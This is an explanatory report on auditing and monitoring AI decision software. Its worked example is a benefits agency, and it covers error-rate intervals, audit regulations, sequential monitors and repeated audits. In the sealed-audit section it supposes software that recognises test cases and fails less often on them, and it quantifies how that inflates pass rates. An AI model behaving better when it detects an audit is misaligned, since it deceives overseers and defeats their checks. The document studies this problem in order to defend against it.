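Merging the sampling interval and the range due to shift into a single range would hide how the agency can narrow each. If the auditor tested 1,600 claims and found the same share of errors, the sampling interval would shrink to between 2.4% and 4.2%, and the software would pass. The range due to shift would not change. To narrow it, the agency would need a better forecast or a cap on how many self-employed people's claims the software handles.

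The ranges also rest on different kinds of evidence. Random sampling justifies the "95%" attached to the first, but the limits of 20% and 35% are the agency's judgement, and nobody can say how often such judgements are right. A combined "95% interval" would make the forecast look more precise than it is.

Sampling error and changes in the population are reported separately, but both can affect the estimate at once. If self-employed people file 35% of claims, a rough 95% interval for the error rate, accounting for sampling error, is 2% to 6.3%. The auditor can also suggest that the agency monitor the self-employed share, since the estimated error rate reaches 5% when self-employed people file 44% of claims.

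### "No significant difference"

Auditors often cover small groups in one sentence of the report, stating that they found no significant difference between groups. Suppose 20 of 400 claims come from students, and the software makes 8 errors on the other 380 (2.1%). Under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, the students' error rate would be significantly higher only if they had at least 3 errors. If their true rate were 6%, about three times everyone else's, the chance of 3 or more errors would be only 12%, so the auditor would report no significant difference nearly nine times out of ten.

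With 1 error among the 20 students, their observed error rate would be 5%, with an exact interval from 0.1% to 25%. Their true error rate could be lower than everyone else's or more than ten times as high. Reporting the interval makes this clear, while reporting "no significant difference" sounds reassuring. The National Physical Laboratory's rating of Corsight's face recognition software as equitable had the same weakness, because it was based on seven false alerts.

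To show that two groups have similar error rates, an auditor has to set a margin in advance, such as 2 percentage points, and then show that the whole interval for the difference lies within it. Researchers in the Swedish mammography trial did something similar when they fixed the largest increase in interval cancers they would accept. With 20 students, no result could meet a 2-point margin, so the auditor should report that the sample is too small to determine whether the error rates are similar.

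### Point estimate, upper bound or expected cost

With 13 errors, the agency's decision depends on the rule it uses. Suppose an officer's 20 minutes on a claim cost £10, the software costs £1 per claim, and officers working by hand err on 1% of claims. Suppose also that passing an ineligible claim costs £200 on average and refusing an eligible one costs the claimant £700. For the 13 errors in the audit, that averages about £300 each (the undecided claim costs only an officer's time). If the officers' own mistakes cost the same on average, the cost per claim is

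software: 3.25% × £300 + £1 = £10.75

officers: 1% × £300 + £10 = £13

| Rule | What the agency compares | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 3.25% with the 5% limit | Use the software |
| Upper bound | 5.5% with the 5% limit | Don't use it |
| Expected cost | £10.75 with £13 | Use the software |

The point estimate is the weakest of the three rules because it doesn't account for sample size. An audit of 31 claims with one error would give almost the same figure, and the agency would treat it as equally good evidence.

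Judging software by the upper bound means it passes only if the audit provides strong evidence that its error rate is within the limit, so good software often fails. Software with a true error rate of 3.25%, well within the limit, would fail about two audits in three.

Unlike the other two rules, expected cost accounts for how bad each error is and what the alternative costs. But the result depends on figures that people can dispute. If refusing an eligible claim costs claimants more than about £1,130 on average, for example because some lose their homes, the officers become the cheaper choice. Expected cost also gives a £1 loss the same weight whoever bears it.

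Different people lose in each case. If the agency adopts software that errs too often, eligible claimants go without money they are owed, and taxpayers fund payments to people who don't qualify. If it rejects software that is good enough, the developer loses a sale, taxpayers pay for officers' time, and claimants may wait longer for a decision. The agency saves on staff whether or not the software's decisions are right, so it has a reason to prefer a lenient rule. This is an argument for having someone else set the limit, or at least setting it before the audit.

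A decision-maker who counts only the system's errors can also overvalue a safeguard that reduces them. deVadoss simulated 2,000 cases in which a system's failure rate jumped from 2% to 20% halfway through. Handing cases to a fallback once a monitor raised an alarm cut the failures from 220 to 41. But when each case the fallback handled was counted as a fifth of a failure, the total loss was 229, compared with 220 without the fallback.

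From the subgroup results, the benefits agency can find a better option than adopting or rejecting the software for all claims. It could use the software only for claims from people in employment and have officers handle the rest. The overall figure alone would not have revealed this option. The software costs 10% × £300 + £1 = £31 per claim from self-employed people, far more than an officer, but only £4 per claim from people in employment. Splitting the work this way would lower the average cost to about £6.25 per claim, assuming that errors cost the same in both groups. The upper bound on the software's error rate for claims from people in employment is 2.9%, or 3.2% after allowing for the fact that the agency picked the better of two groups, and both are within the limit.

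More testing would be worthwhile too. Over the next 50,000 claims, using the software instead of officers would save about £112,500 if the estimate of 3.25% is right, but would cost an extra £225,000 if the true rate is 5.5%. Having two officers mark another 1,000 claims would cost about £20,000. The auditor would have to fix the new sample size and pass mark beforehand and report the audit as a second attempt.

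### What current rules require

No law discussed here requires a report as full as the one above.

| Rule | What someone must report | Interval required? | Subgroup results required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Accuracy and how the provider measured it | No | "When appropriate" |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Selection rates in hiring | No | Yes, by sex and race or ethnicity |
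| US FDA draft guidance on AI devices (2025) | Performance of a medical device | Recommended | Recommended |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with safety procedures | No | No |

The EU AI Act comes closest to covering the benefits software, since it classes systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to also include any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy and, "when appropriate", performance for specific groups. Neither article mentions a sample size or an interval. A provider could probably comply by declaring 98% accuracy on last year's claims and noting that the software does worse on claims from self-employed people.

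The test data have to meet a stricter standard. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires data sets to be "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose and to reflect the setting of use. That could rule out a test set with too few self-employed people, but the article doesn't specify how to determine how many are enough. Article 15 leaves measurement methods to benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage.

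These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing delays in preparing technical standards, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For systems that public authorities already use before those dates, the deadline can be as late as 2 August 2030. The regulation also lets more organisations process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect bias. That could help auditors who lack group labels.

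An independent auditor may never see the software, because providers assess their own systems for most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including benefit decisions. deVadoss mainly objects that this assessment treats conformity as a lasting property of the product. The provider carries it out before sale and repeats it after a substantial modification, but the Act sets no confidence level or expiry date for the result. A declared error rate could therefore go unrevised for years while the mix of claims changed.

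New York City regulates software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Under City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and information about the audit is public. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), from the city department that enforces the law, requires the auditor to calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex and each race or ethnicity. The auditor then divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio.

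The audit measures selection rates rather than error rates, so it can show that a tool favours one group but not whether it chooses the right people. A tool that picked applicants at random would be useless, yet its impact ratios would be close to 1.

The rule also lets the auditor leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. Basing the exclusion on the group's share of the data instead of the number of people in it has odd results. Suppose that at each of two companies the tool selects 20% of a small group and 30% of the group with the highest selection rate, which gives an impact ratio of 0.67.

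| | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 50,000 | 900 |
| Members of the small group | 900 (1.8%) | 20 (2.2%) |
| Auditor may omit the impact ratio | Yes | No |
| Rough 95% interval for the ratio | 0.58 to 0.76 | 0.19 to 1.46 |

The large company's auditor may omit a disparity that chance can't explain, while the small company's auditor must publish an almost meaningless ratio. Readers can still calculate the omitted ratio and its interval because, according to National Law Review, the published results must include the number of applicants in every category and the number whose category is unknown, along with selection rates.

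The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers give the agency performance estimates with confidence intervals and results for relevant subgroups. This comes closest to the full statement above, but FDA guidance is not binding, and a hospital may see much less than the manufacturer submits.

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor signed the law on 6 July 2026 and that it sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audits start in 2028 and apply to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

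These audits check procedures. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons, and the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied. Levi and colleagues describe this as an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations, but the Act limits the audit to the section on frameworks and transparency reports, which does not include the duty to report safety incidents. A developer could pass the audit even if its models often gave wrong answers about benefit claims.

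### The dispute over third-party assessors

Critics of these schemes most often complain that nobody has settled what a competent audit is. In a comment on New York City's draft rules, published in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools Updated*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, objected that the law defined the impact ratio but not the procedures that would make an audit adequate. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, a speaker presenting OpenAI's work with outside evaluators said that there is no clear framework for determining which evaluators are trustworthy and in what areas.

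Buyers have the same difficulty. According to Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, organisations that use AI want independent assurance they can point to but have no reliable way to judge its quality. Fathom campaigns for independent verification of AI, so it has a reason to stress the demand. Buyers can still check some things without expert help, such as whether the report includes the number of cases and how the auditor chose them.

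Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes a similar complaint about an accord between the White House and large AI companies, released on 29 September 2026. The accord calls for outside assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter requirements for assessors. Accreditation would keep out some poor auditors, but it could also keep out university researchers who don't sell assessments, like those who tested Epic's sepsis model.

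The Illinois law is more specific about independence. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and pays the fee, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models this pressure in audits of AI agents. In its model, an auditor who finds a fault reports it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on how independent the auditor is. Those figures are assumptions, and nobody has measured the actual rates.

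The same model includes technical dependence. An audit adds something only when it catches faults the developer missed. If the auditor grades results with an AI model from the same family as the one under test, both AI models may make the same mistakes, and the audit may add little even if the auditor has no financial ties to the developer.

The Illinois law entitles auditors to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted documents, but developers may require them to read the materials on company premises and forbid them to copy anything or take notes. These limits make it harder for others to check the auditor's conclusions, though they protect trade secrets and security. Publishing the counts for each group in an error-rate audit would let outsiders recompute the intervals without seeing individual cases.

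A law can also fail because it is poorly enforced. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of its hiring law "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, adds that the law seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. It also warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public.

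*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objects to the whole approach where human extinction is at stake. It argues that experts disagree so widely about the danger that developers should have to prove their work safe before they continue. For an ordinary error rate, an audit can put the burden of proof on the developer by requiring the upper bound to be below the limit. The objection is much stronger for a rare catastrophe, because no feasible number of test cases would bring the bound low enough.

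Imperfect audits are useful because without them people often have to rely on the developer's own figure. The National Physical Laboratory's test revealed large differences between groups in software that the police were already using, although it did not forecast error rates in real police searches. The Michigan study of the sepsis model covered a single medical centre, but it gave other hospitals a reason to check the model on their own patients. Neither audit could have justified calling the system safe everywhere. However, finding a serious fault takes much less evidence than ruling one out, so an audit too weak to certify a system can still give a buyer good reason to reject it.

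## Checking the estimate after release

Suppose the benefits software passes its second audit and the agency starts using it. Each new claim can help test the audited error rate, but only if someone works out the correct answer. Officers therefore recheck one in 20 claims, chosen at random. They recheck 2,500 of the 50,000 claims that arrive in a year, which takes about 830 hours. The audited rate expires after those 50,000 claims, or earlier if the software or the rules change or the rechecks trigger an alarm. Officers then decide every claim by hand until a new audit.

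### Tests that stay valid under continuous checking

Running an ordinary significance test on each week's rechecks, and stopping the software if the result is significant, is likely to cause a needless stop within a year. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%.

The betting method from the search for unlisted subgroups avoids this. For each rechecked claim, the auditor bets that the error rate is above 5%, and raises the alarm if the initial £1 grows to £20. This keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole year within the 5% the agency agreed to, however often the auditor checks the results.

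The difficulty is that the software may work well for months before it deteriorates. If the auditor bets on a rate of 8% while the true rate is 2%, the £1 typically shrinks to less than a billionth of a pound after 1,000 rechecks. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, solves this by splitting the £1 among bets with different starting points. Half goes on a bet that starts at the first claim, a sixth on one that starts at the second, and 1/(t(t + 1)) on one that starts at claim t. The shares add up to £1, so the guarantee still holds. After each claim the auditor has

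multiplier for this claim × (money so far + new stake)

This reserves some money for a late change, but the late stakes are tiny. The stake for the 1,000th recheck is about a millionth of a pound and has to grow 20-million-fold to raise an alarm by itself.

Farran's monitor detects changes in how well a model's predicted probabilities match the outcomes, so it is not designed to detect a model that has been consistently bad since its release. The benefits software could have been worse from the first day than the audit suggested, so the agency's monitor should compare the live error rate with the 5% limit as well as with earlier months.

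### How long a rise goes unnoticed

*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives a formula for the expected delay before an alarm:

number of checks ≈ ln(1 ÷ false alarm rate) ÷ average growth per check

Growth here means the increase in the logarithm of the auditor's money. If the auditor bets on the true rate p, the average growth is p × ln(p/0.05) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/0.95). The table applies this formula to the benefits software.

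| Error rate after the change | Rechecks before an alarm | Claims decided in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3,000 | 60,000 |
| 8% | 370 | 7,400 |
| 10% | 145 | 2,900 |
| 20% | 21 | 430 |

A rate of 6% would probably go unnoticed until the audit expired. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume the auditor guesses the new rate correctly and starts betting with a full £1 when the rate changes.

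deVadoss's simulation of a switch to a fallback used a monitor without these advantages. The failure rate rose halfway through each run of 2,000 cases. When it jumped from 2% to 20%, the monitor raised an alarm in every run, after 55 further cases on average. When it rose to 8%, the monitor raised an alarm in only 45% of runs. Those alarms took 490 cases on average, and the typical delay must be longer, because that average leaves out the runs that ended without an alarm. Switching to the fallback after an alarm reduced the average number of failures per run only from 100 to 84.

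The simulated monitor also had immediate data on whether each case was a failure. The agency rechecks one claim in 20, so 490 rechecks would require 9,800 claims, or about ten weeks. In that time, software with an 8% error rate would make nearly 600 more wrong decisions than software with a 2% rate.

A problem in a small subgroup can go undetected much longer. Only about 25 of the year's rechecks would involve foreign documents. If the software erred on 15% of those claims, even an ideal monitor for that group would need about 43 rechecks to detect the problem, which would take about 20 months. Rechecking all 500 of the group's claims each year would cut the time to about a month.

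### When correct answers come late or never

The agency's officers can work out the correct answer to any claim, but many users of AI can't get correct answers so easily. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, note that in medicine these answers are often delayed, costly or unavailable. They cite a review that found post-release surveillance plans for only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA. Complaints are a poor substitute for random checks, because a claimant may appeal against a wrong refusal but few would appeal against a payment they shouldn't have received.

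*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled user data has fallen too far below its accuracy on a labelled holdout, meaning cases with known answers that the developer didn't use for training. The developer first trains a simple model on other labelled cases to predict, from signals such as the classifier's confidence, how likely each answer is to be correct. The method then compares the model's average prediction on the holdout with its average on the user data. It returns "suitable" only if there is strong evidence that accuracy has not fallen by more than a chosen margin, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

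Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 experiments on a land-use classifier with the margin set to zero. The method never returned "suitable" in the about 8,400 experiments where accuracy fell by more than 3 percentage points on the new data, but it sometimes did after smaller falls. That is a serious limitation for the benefits agency, because a 3-point fall would raise its software's error rate from 2% to 5%.

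The method also works only under certain conditions:

- The only change may be a covariate shift, so a new savings limit would go undetected.
- The predicted chances of being correct must be accurate on average for the new data as well as the old.
- The new data must be representative, and nobody may have manipulated them to get a better result.

A small labelled sample of the new data helps with the second condition, because the developer can use it to correct the margin:

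corrected margin = margin + overestimate on the holdout − overestimate on the new data

Suppose the margin is 3 points, and the model overestimates accuracy by 0.2 points on the holdout and 2 points on the new claims. The corrected margin is 1.2 points. But if the 2-point overestimate was estimated from 100 marked claims, its typical sampling error is about 2 points, which is larger than the corrected margin. Pouget and colleagues did not apply this correction in their main experiments.

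Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, instead compare a model's answers with those of many slightly different versions of it. They raise an alarm if the strongest disagreement is unusually high compared with disagreement on the original data. Their guarantees also depend on assumptions about the shift. The chosen false alarm rate applies to each batch of new cases, so weekly checks would again accumulate false alarms.

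A few true labels remove the need for such assumptions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, adapt prediction-powered inference, which combines true labels with machine-made ones, to continuous checking. They tested the method on a language model that started to receive harder questions, using one true label and 15 machine-made ones at each step. The model's average error rate passed the allowed level at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 using the true labels alone. This gain is modest, and their usual setting allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, five times the agency's figure.

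Their monitor tracks the average error rate since release, so a long period with few errors can delay the alarm. If the benefits software erred on 2% of its first 10,000 claims and 8% after that, its average would not reach 5% until it had handled another 10,000.

### The obstacles NIST lists

NIST's AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), draws on three workshops and 87 papers. The obstacles it lists include a lack of correct answers to check outputs against and the difficulty of detecting gradual deterioration. Some problems also become visible only after someone has kept consistent records for years.

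Those records may be hard to assemble. If one company hosts the agency's document reader and another hosts its language model, an auditor may have to combine both companies' logs to find out why a claim went wrong. The logs contain claimants' personal details, so privacy law may prevent the companies from sharing them. Practitioners also told NIST that monitoring is expensive, qualified staff are hard to find and no trusted standards exist for methods or tools. Companies have little incentive to report incidents that could embarrass them.

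Rao and colleagues collected these views but did not measure how common each obstacle is. They also list questions that practitioners have not agreed on, including how often to monitor, what should trigger a new evaluation and how monitoring differs from auditing.

### Sealed audits

An audit can also take place during live use. This helps if a model might detect a test and behave better, because the auditor can hide which live cases count towards the audit. deVadoss calls this a sealed audit. For the benefits software, it would work as follows.

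1. Before the next 12,500 claims arrive, the auditor picks 400 of their positions in the queue at random, such as the 31st and the 78th.
2. The auditor combines this list with a secret random number, computes a cryptographic commitment (a kind of digital fingerprint) and publishes it.
3. The software handles all 12,500 claims as usual.
4. Officers mark the results for the 400 claims on the list.
5. The auditor publishes the list and the secret number, and anyone can check that they match the fingerprint.

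Nobody can work out the list from the fingerprint, so neither the software nor the agency can give those claims special treatment. The auditor also can't swap claims after seeing the results, because a different list would not match the fingerprint.

The table shows how likely unacceptable software is to pass a 400-case audit against the 5% limit. As in deVadoss's earlier example, the software fails 60% less often on cases it recognises as tests.

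| Share of test cases recognised | Passes if the true rate is 6% | Passes if the true rate is 8% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |
| Half | 8.7% | 0.5% |
| All | 74.3% | 37.1% |
| Sealed audit | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |

A sealed audit requires the agency to keep the file and result for every claim, since it doesn't know which ones the auditor chose. Officers must be able to establish the correct answer afterwards, and the software must not be able to detect their marking while it is still deciding claims. The people who do the marking must also be independent of the agency, because an agency that controlled the marking could falsify the audit's result even if the auditor had hidden the sample well.

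The claims must also come from real use. In a silent trial, sealing would hide from the software which claims count, but it might still detect that the whole trial was a test.

The same sample can be used to score the auditor's pre-release forecast of the error rate. For each claim, the score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 for an error, 0 otherwise), and a lower total is better. If the true rate is 5%, an auditor who forecast 2% would score better than one who forecast 5% in only about 6% of sealed audits of 400 claims.

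### New audits after updates

An audit is no longer valid once the system is updated, because old measurements can mislead. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) gives an example from a system that retrieves documents to help a language model answer questions, with a target miss rate of 10%. When a smaller model replaced the original and the system kept its old calibration, the miss rate rose to 16.4%. Recalibrating on fresh data kept it at 9.9%.

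But each new audit gives bad software another chance to pass by luck. deVadoss simulated 5,000 sequences of 24 audits, with 400 cases per audit. In each audit, the software had a 70% chance of being acceptable, with a 2% failure rate. Otherwise it was borderline, with a failure rate of exactly 5%, and should have failed the audit. The simulation compared three ways of setting the allowed chance of a false pass.

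| Schedule | Sequences with at least one false pass | Acceptable versions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Same test every time | 23.1% | 94% |
| Halving | 1.0% | 21% |
| Alpha-investing | 33.8% | 92% |

The same test at a 5% level allows 12 errors in 400. A borderline version then passes about 3.5% of the time, and the average sequence contains about seven of them, which explains the 23.1%.

Halving the allowed chance of a false pass at each audit gives 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and so on, so the total can never exceed 5%. But good software soon stops passing. By the fifteenth audit, it passes only if it makes no more than 2 errors in 400, and software with a true error rate of 2% would do that about once in 76 attempts.

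Alpha-investing treats the allowed chance of error as a budget. Each audit uses part of it, and each pass restores some. The method limits, roughly, the share of passes that are false, but not the chance of at least one false pass. In the simulation, that share was 2.7%, within the 5% limit.

Repeating the same test did better than alpha-investing on both measures in the table, but only because most of the simulated versions were good. If a developer kept submitting borderline versions, repeating the test would give each one the same chance of passing, while under alpha-investing each failure would shrink the budget and make the next audit harder to pass.

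Repeated audits are most likely to produce a false pass when the software's failure rate is right at the limit. When deVadoss gave the unacceptable versions a failure rate of 8% instead of 5%, fewer than one sequence in 1,000 contained a false pass under any schedule. A developer might also split one product into several to get a new budget for each. deVadoss suggests giving the whole firm a single budget, which it could divide among its products as it liked.

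### Recurring local validation

Some medical researchers want repeated local tests to replace external validation, the usual standard of evidence, in which a model is tested on one or a few outside datasets. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that passing such a test does not prove that a model works generally. Researchers often choose the datasets because they are available, and a model's inputs may reflect how a particular hospital works as well as its patients' biology. Youssef and colleagues argue that if a model for predicting readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, that result would need explaining.

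One proposal is for each hospital to test the model on its own past records, run it silently, fine-tune it on the new data, and then keep testing it during use. The hospital would need cases not used in fine-tuning to measure the fine-tuned model's error rate.

Someone must still decide whether to deploy a system before its first use. Youssef and colleagues partly accept this, since they require a local test before every deployment. But a hospital also has to choose which products to test, and a regulator may have to decide whether to allow a product before most hospitals have tried it. Outside evidence helps with both decisions. A small hospital may also have too few cases for a precise local test.

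*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that models are never truly validated because their performance varies between places and over time, but it still calls for validation before clinical use. *From bedside to bench* calls external validation essential for any tool meant for use outside the setting where it was developed, and adds that validation after release has its own difficulties. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* suggests matching the evidence to the planned use. Local and silent tests may be enough for a tool that stays in one hospital, but external validation becomes important for one that has to work in many.

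A gradual release makes the initial decision to deploy less risky. The benefits agency could start with 2,000 claims and have officers recheck every result before the claimant receives a decision. If the true error rate were 8%, an ideal monitor would raise the alarm after about 370 claims, and the officers would already have had the chance to correct the software's mistakes.
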